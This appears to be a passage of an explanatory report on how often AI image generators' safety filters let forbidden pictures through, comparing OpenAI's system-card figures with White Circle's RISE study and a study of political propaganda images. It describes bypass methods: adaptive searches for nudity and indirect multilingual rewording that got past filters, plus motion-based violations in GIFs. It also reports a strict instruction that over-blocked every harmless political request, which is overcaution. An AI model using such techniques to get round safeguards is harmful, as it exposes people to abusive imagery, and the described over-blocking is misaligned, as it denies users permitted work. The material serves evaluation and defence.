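Enforcement of the EU ban has started unevenly. UA.News reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU still accessible on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national authorities that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised the lack of a framework in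 those three countries the week before.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

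## 2026: How much layered filters catch

The European ban requires a provider's safeguards to sufficiently reduce the likelihood of forbidden intimate pictures, so it matters how often filters fail. That rate can't be determined from individual pictures and forum posts, and Mindgard gave no success rate for its ChatGPT findings. In 2026, OpenAI published measurements for three successive versions of its image generator. On OpenAI's own test prompts, roughly 1% to 2% of attempts would have produced a forbidden picture. Outside researchers who adapted their requests to the filters succeeded more often, in one study up to 86% of the time.

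### The checks OpenAI describes

In its April card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes three points at which it can stop a picture. Safety classifiers first check the request and refuse it if they flag it as breaking the rules. A safety reasoning model then checks everything that goes into the image model, including any photograph the user has uploaded, and later checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

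In the September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes the same structure except for the first step. It says a language model now checks the request against its policies, where the April card had classifiers. It also says it trained the safety reasoning model to consider the intent behind a prompt as well as the rules. OpenAI doesn't mention blocklists or comparisons with the embeddings of forbidden concepts in either card, though it may still use them. Blocklists were prominent in its account of DALL·E's older filters.

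A model that applies a written policy can cover a new kind of harm once someone writes the rule. For the 2.0 card, OpenAI asked for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to be potentially useful. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological policy for pictures and had the safety reasoning model apply it to all inputs and outputs. The new rule covers such infographics, which a nudity filter would have passed.

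OpenAI tested this check on 772 pictures but reported only that recall and precision (the share of flagged pictures that break the rule) were comparable to those of its text checks. It published much more detailed figures for the filters as a whole.

### Twenty-seven pictures that passed both checks

For the main test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content, and generated 3,112 pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and, by consensus, marked 685 (22.0%) as forbidden. OpenAI then worked out which of those 685 each check would have stopped.

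The prompt check would have stopped 529, or 77.2%. The output check would have stopped 598, or 87.3%. Together they would have stopped 658, which gives a combined recall of 96.1% and leaves 27 forbidden pictures that would have reached the user. The published totals are enough to fill in the overlap:

| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output check caught it** | 469 | 129 |
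| **Output check missed it** | 60 | 27 |

The output check alone would have let 87 forbidden pictures through. Adding the prompt check cuts that number by more than two-thirds.

If the two checks failed independently, the reduction would have been larger. The prompt check missed 156 of the 685 pictures and the output check missed 87. With independent errors, the number that both missed would be

685 × (156 ÷ 685) × (87 ÷ 685) ≈ 20.

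The actual number was 27, about a third more. The prompt check missed 31% of the pictures that the output check missed and 22% of those it caught, so the two checks had a modest tendency to fail on the same pictures. If their errors were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 20.

OpenAI does not describe the 27 pictures, but both checks may have missed some of them for the same reason. The checks apply the same policy, so a request that misleadingly claims an educational purpose could qualify for an exception in both. Some pictures may also have been borderline cases that the grader judged more strictly than either check did.

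The grader may also make the same mistakes as the safety reasoning model. OpenAI says that it ran the grader with "high reasoning effort", which suggests that the two are the same general kind of model. If both wrongly judged a picture acceptable, it would not be counted in the 685 or the 27, and the recall of 96.1% would not reflect it. Human graders might have found more forbidden pictures, or decided that some of the 685 were acceptable.

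Outside estimates of how often output checks fail vary widely. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* found that classifiers, including general models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, misjudged between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual pictures in a large synthetic collection. OpenAI's output check missed 12.7% of forbidden pictures of all kinds, which is within that range.

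### A lower recall with the same result

ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about a request before drawing. OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. On the same prompts, the share of forbidden pictures fell from 22.0% to 6.7%. The first run produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI repeated the prompts until it had 6,944 pictures, 464 of them forbidden.

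The filters caught a smaller share of these. The prompt check would have stopped 222 (47.8%) and the output check 357 (76.9%). Together they would have stopped 406, a recall of 87.5%, and missed 58. Independent errors would have left

464 × (242 ÷ 464) × (107 ÷ 464) ≈ 56,

so in thinking mode there is almost no sign that the checks failed together. OpenAI drew some of these pictures from repeated runs of the same prompts, which makes the count less informative than 464 separate requests would be.

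Although recall fell by nearly nine percentage points, users would have received forbidden pictures at almost the same rate. That rate is the share of forbidden pictures the model draws, multiplied by the share the filters miss:

- standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%
- thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%

Recall was most likely lower because thinking mode had already made the most obvious requests safe, leaving the filters with harder cases. A reader who compared only recall would conclude that thinking mode was less safe, while one who compared only the final rate might not notice that the filters caught a smaller share of the remaining unsafe pictures.

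Neither the April card nor the September card reports how often the checks refuse requests that the rules allow, though OpenAI published such figures for ChatGPT's 2025 generator. Without an equivalent figure for 2026, outsiders cannot tell whether high recall comes from more accurate checks or from refusing more requests overall.

### Small differences between versions

The September card covers two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare. In OpenAI's tests, 1.09% of attempts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare produced a forbidden picture that the filters would not have blocked. The rate for ChatGPT Images 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%.

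None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI used a McNemar test, which excludes the prompts on which two models had the same outcome and checks whether one model did better on the rest more often than chance would explain.

The sexual category shows why an apparently large improvement can fail such a test. The failure rate fell from 2.07% for ChatGPT Images 2.0 to 0.52% for Sunburst. These percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which case the older model let through four pictures and Sunburst one. If Sunburst's failure was on a prompt the older model also failed, the two models differed on only three prompts. If the models were equally good, all three differences would favour the same model a quarter of the time by chance.

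Sunburst relied much more on its filters for sexual prompts than for hateful ones. With sexual prompts, the filters blocked 89.1% of attempts and the model produced an acceptable picture in 10.4%. With hateful prompts, the filters blocked 11.9% of attempts and the model produced an acceptable picture in 87.7%. The sexual prompts may have been more direct, but a reliable way past the filters would probably still help an attacker more with sexual content than with hateful content.

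OpenAI's cards are also hard to compare with each other. In April, 27 of 3,112 attempts with ChatGPT Images 2.0 (about 0.9%) would have given the user a forbidden picture. In September, the figure for the same product was 1.64%. OpenAI does not explain the increase, which is larger than the difference between the old and new models in the September test. New prompts, a different grader or altered filters could each have caused it.

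OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.6 on 4 November. According to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), the release's system card reports a test of 3,077 difficult prompts. The filters let through a forbidden result for 1.72% of the prompts (about 53) with the new Sunburst and 2.14% (about 66) with the new Flare. Both rates are higher than the September rates, but OpenAI found no significant overall difference between the new versions and their predecessors.

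The new model can also make animated GIFs by drawing a sequence of frames and playing them in a loop (Mediasat, *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs*, 2026). A filter that examines each frame separately can miss a violation that lies in the movement. In a hypothetical example, every frame shows two people standing at the top of a staircase, and only the order of the frames shows that one is pushing the other. Arab48 reports that OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some stricter than those for still pictures, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect.

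### White Circle's tests of nudity filters

In September 2026, the AI security company White Circle released *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that reported much higher failure rates. *RISE* used an automated search to find requests that would get forbidden pictures from commercial generators. It focused on nudity because every service tested prohibited it, and because people agreed more about what counted as nudity than about what counted as violence or hate.

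The researchers generated three pictures for each request and counted a success if at least one broke the rule, excluding borderline pictures. They labelled about 1,300 pictures by hand. Their best confirmed success rate on current and older commercial models was 13%.

Even with nudity, the labelling involved a good deal of judgement. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity and between 0.24 and 0.38 for the other categories, so two careful teams could report different failure rates for the same violent pictures.

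Automatic judges did worse. NudeNet, the detector that Zhang and colleagues used to measure their defence for Stable Diffusion, found only 24% of the violations that people had confirmed in GPT-Image-2's pictures and 8% of those in DALL·E 3's. Q16, which compares embeddings, found 19% and 57% respectively, but only 27% of the DALL·E 3 pictures it flagged were real violations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given written criteria, found about 70% for each model, and about two-thirds of the pictures it flagged were real violations. All these pictures had already passed the services' own filters, so the scores are weak evidence of how well NudeNet or Q16 would handle an ordinary nude photograph.

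The choice of judge can greatly change a published bypass rate. When Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored earlier automated methods with stricter criteria, reported success rates of up to about 30% fell to nearly zero. Some of those methods had mainly learned to produce harmless pictures that a weak judge misclassified as nudity.

The filter's threshold also mattered. On the researchers' own test system, one method succeeded with 13% of pictures when the output filter blocked only scores above 0.85, but with none when they lowered the threshold to 0.05. A threshold that low would presumably block many harmless pictures too, which an attack's success rate does not measure.

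After its original tests, White Circle tried its technique on newer models. Google's Nano Banana 2.1 failed in 20.7% of attempts, compared with 9.5% for Nano Banana 2, according to EURweb, which relays a report by Startup Fortune. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare failed in 7.8%, compared with 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. DALL·E 3, which OpenAI had retired in May, failed in 13.3%.

The headline of Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026) gives the attack a 13% success rate against ChatGPT, but that figure matches the result for the retired DALL·E 3. The rate for GPT-Image-2 was about a quarter as high.

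Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports two possible reasons White Circle gave for the newer models' higher rates. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have prioritized new abilities over safeguards. White Circle has not established either. The rise could also come from a change in the filters, or from luck in the search, because a few productive ideas can generate many successful requests.

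White Circle has a commercial interest in alarming results. Its founder, Denis Shilov, argues that AI developers test their own systems, publish their own results and set their own standards, and he wants governments to require independent safety evaluations. A security company could profit from such a rule. OpenAI has the opposite interest when it grades its own filters, so neither company's figures are enough on their own to establish how well the filters work. OpenAI and Google did not answer Ars Technica's questions about White Circle's findings.

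White Circle plans to release its testing software and its written criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury, but keep the successful prompts and strategies private. The release would let other researchers check how it measured success.

### Why 1.41% and 7.8% are not rival estimates

Flare's failure rate was 1.41% in OpenAI's test and 7.8% in White Circle's. The two tests counted different things, so the gap does not show that OpenAI understated its failures.

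OpenAI counted single attempts, whereas White Circle gave each request three chances to get a picture through. A filter with a 2% failure rate by OpenAI's count would therefore have a failure rate of about 6% by White Circle's (1 − 0.98³), if the results of the three attempts are independent.

Pictures from the same request are not independent, because some requests work repeatedly and others never do. White Circle's figures still set limits on the rate per picture. If every successful request produced one forbidden picture out of three, Flare's 7.8% rate per request would mean that 2.6% of its pictures were forbidden. If all three pictures were forbidden each time, the rate per picture would also be 7.8%. The same reasoning gives a range of 1.1% to 3.3% for GPT-Image-2.

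OpenAI's overall rate also covers hate, self-harm, political content and many other categories, while White Circle's covers only nudity. OpenAI's results for sexual content are closer in subject, although the category is broader than nudity:

| Model | OpenAI: all content, one attempt | OpenAI: sexual content, one attempt | White Circle: nudity, any of three pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 / GPT-Image-2 | 1.64% | 2.07% | 3.3% |
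| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 1.41% | 1.04% | 7.8% |

For the older model, OpenAI's 2.07% falls within White Circle's range of 1.1% to 3.3% per picture, so the two results could easily agree. For Flare, the counting method probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the lowest possible rate in White Circle's test, 2.6%, is well above OpenAI's 1.04%. But OpenAI's figure is based on about two pictures, so the true rate on such prompts could be considerably higher.

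The remaining difference is how OpenAI and White Circle chose their requests. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, which allows fair comparisons between versions. But a fixed set can become too easy as developers improve their filters against known failures, and a new model can improve on every prompt in the set and still have a weakness that none of them test. White Circle's search changed its requests according to what got through, so it concentrated on the weaknesses of the model being tested.

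Neither approach measures ordinary use. OpenAI says its prompts do not reflect how often such requests arise, and most users do not run automated searches for forbidden images.

### Political pictures that passed only when reworded

The effect of changing the requests is clearest in a study of political images that Help Net Security described in January 2026 in *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*. The researchers wrote 240 prompts about 36 public figures. Each prompt described a scene that could serve as propaganda, such as an elected leader holding an extremist symbol. They submitted the prompts through the ordinary web interfaces of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which all used OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to generate images.

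The filters blocked all 240 prompts written in plain English. The researchers then expressed the same scenes in indirect, multilingual wording, and up to 86% of the attempts succeeded on one of the three systems. The highest rates on the other two were 68% and 76%.

These count as bypasses here because the filters refused plain requests for such scenes, which shows that OpenAI meant to block them. OpenAI had allowed pictures of adult public figures since March 2025, so the filters could not block every picture of a famous person. They had to detect when a particular person and symbol, each acceptable in some pictures, were forbidden together. Bing Image Creator had the same kind of problem in 2023 with cartoon characters, cockpits and skylines, which are harmless separately.

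Success rates varied by type of scene. Prompts centred on a political symbol succeeded more than 87% of the time on one system. Prompts about an action or a statement succeeded less often, but still more than half the time on the most restrictive system. Rates were high for leaders of several countries, including the United States, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom.

The filters blocked all 240 plain prompts, so a test that used only those prompts would have found no failures. The sample was large enough to rule out frequent failures on plain requests. If the true failure rate had been 1%, the filters would have had only about a 9% chance (0.99²⁴⁰) of blocking all 240. But even a larger sample of plain prompts would not have measured how well the filters block the same requests phrased differently.

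Among the defences the researchers tested, translating each request into the language most closely associated with its political subject cut the success rate of bypass attempts to between about 14% and 18%. This result supports a proposal by Villa and colleagues to translate requests before checking them, which they had not tested on a working service.

A strict instruction to the system stopped every attempt, but it also blocked ordinary political requests. In some cases the system refused every harmless prompt the researchers tried, with recall and the over-blocking rate both at 100%.

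### Making failure rates comparable

Dmitrii Kharlapenko of White Circle told reporters that the field has no agreed minimum standard for testing image generators, according to Infobae. For a usable comparison, testers would need to give the models the same requests over the same period, with the same number of attempts per request and the same rule for what counts as forbidden. OpenAI's September card meets most of these conditions for its own products, so its comparison between versions is more reliable than any comparison between OpenAI's cards.

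Researchers running adaptive tests should also allow the same number of pictures for every model, because a search that tries 5,000 pictures will usually find more weaknesses than one that tries 500. They should repeat the search to see how much the result depends on luck, then retest the successful requests with new pictures, since a request that worked once by chance may otherwise look like a dependable bypass.

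Each test should also include harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. In the political study, the strict instruction would have looked like the best defence if the researchers had recorded only the attacks it stopped.

A failure rate also counts mild and severe violations equally. *A Safety Report* compared Google's Nano Banana Pro with ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 and found that Seedream refused more requests, but the pictures it produced when its filters failed were much more harmful. Under the strongest attacks, 54% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with about 20% of Seedream's. The 46% of Nano Banana Pro's results that were unsafe is far higher than any failure rate White Circle reported for Google's other models. This difference again reflects the choice of attacks and criteria as well as the models themselves.

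To estimate how many forbidden pictures reach users, outsiders would also need to know how often people request them. Users create about 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, according to company figures reported by Mediasat. If one in 100,000 came from a request as difficult as those in the November test, and the filters failed on 1.72% of those requests, about 690 forbidden pictures would get through each week. If one in 1,000 came from such a request, about 69,000 would get through. OpenAI has not published the actual share.
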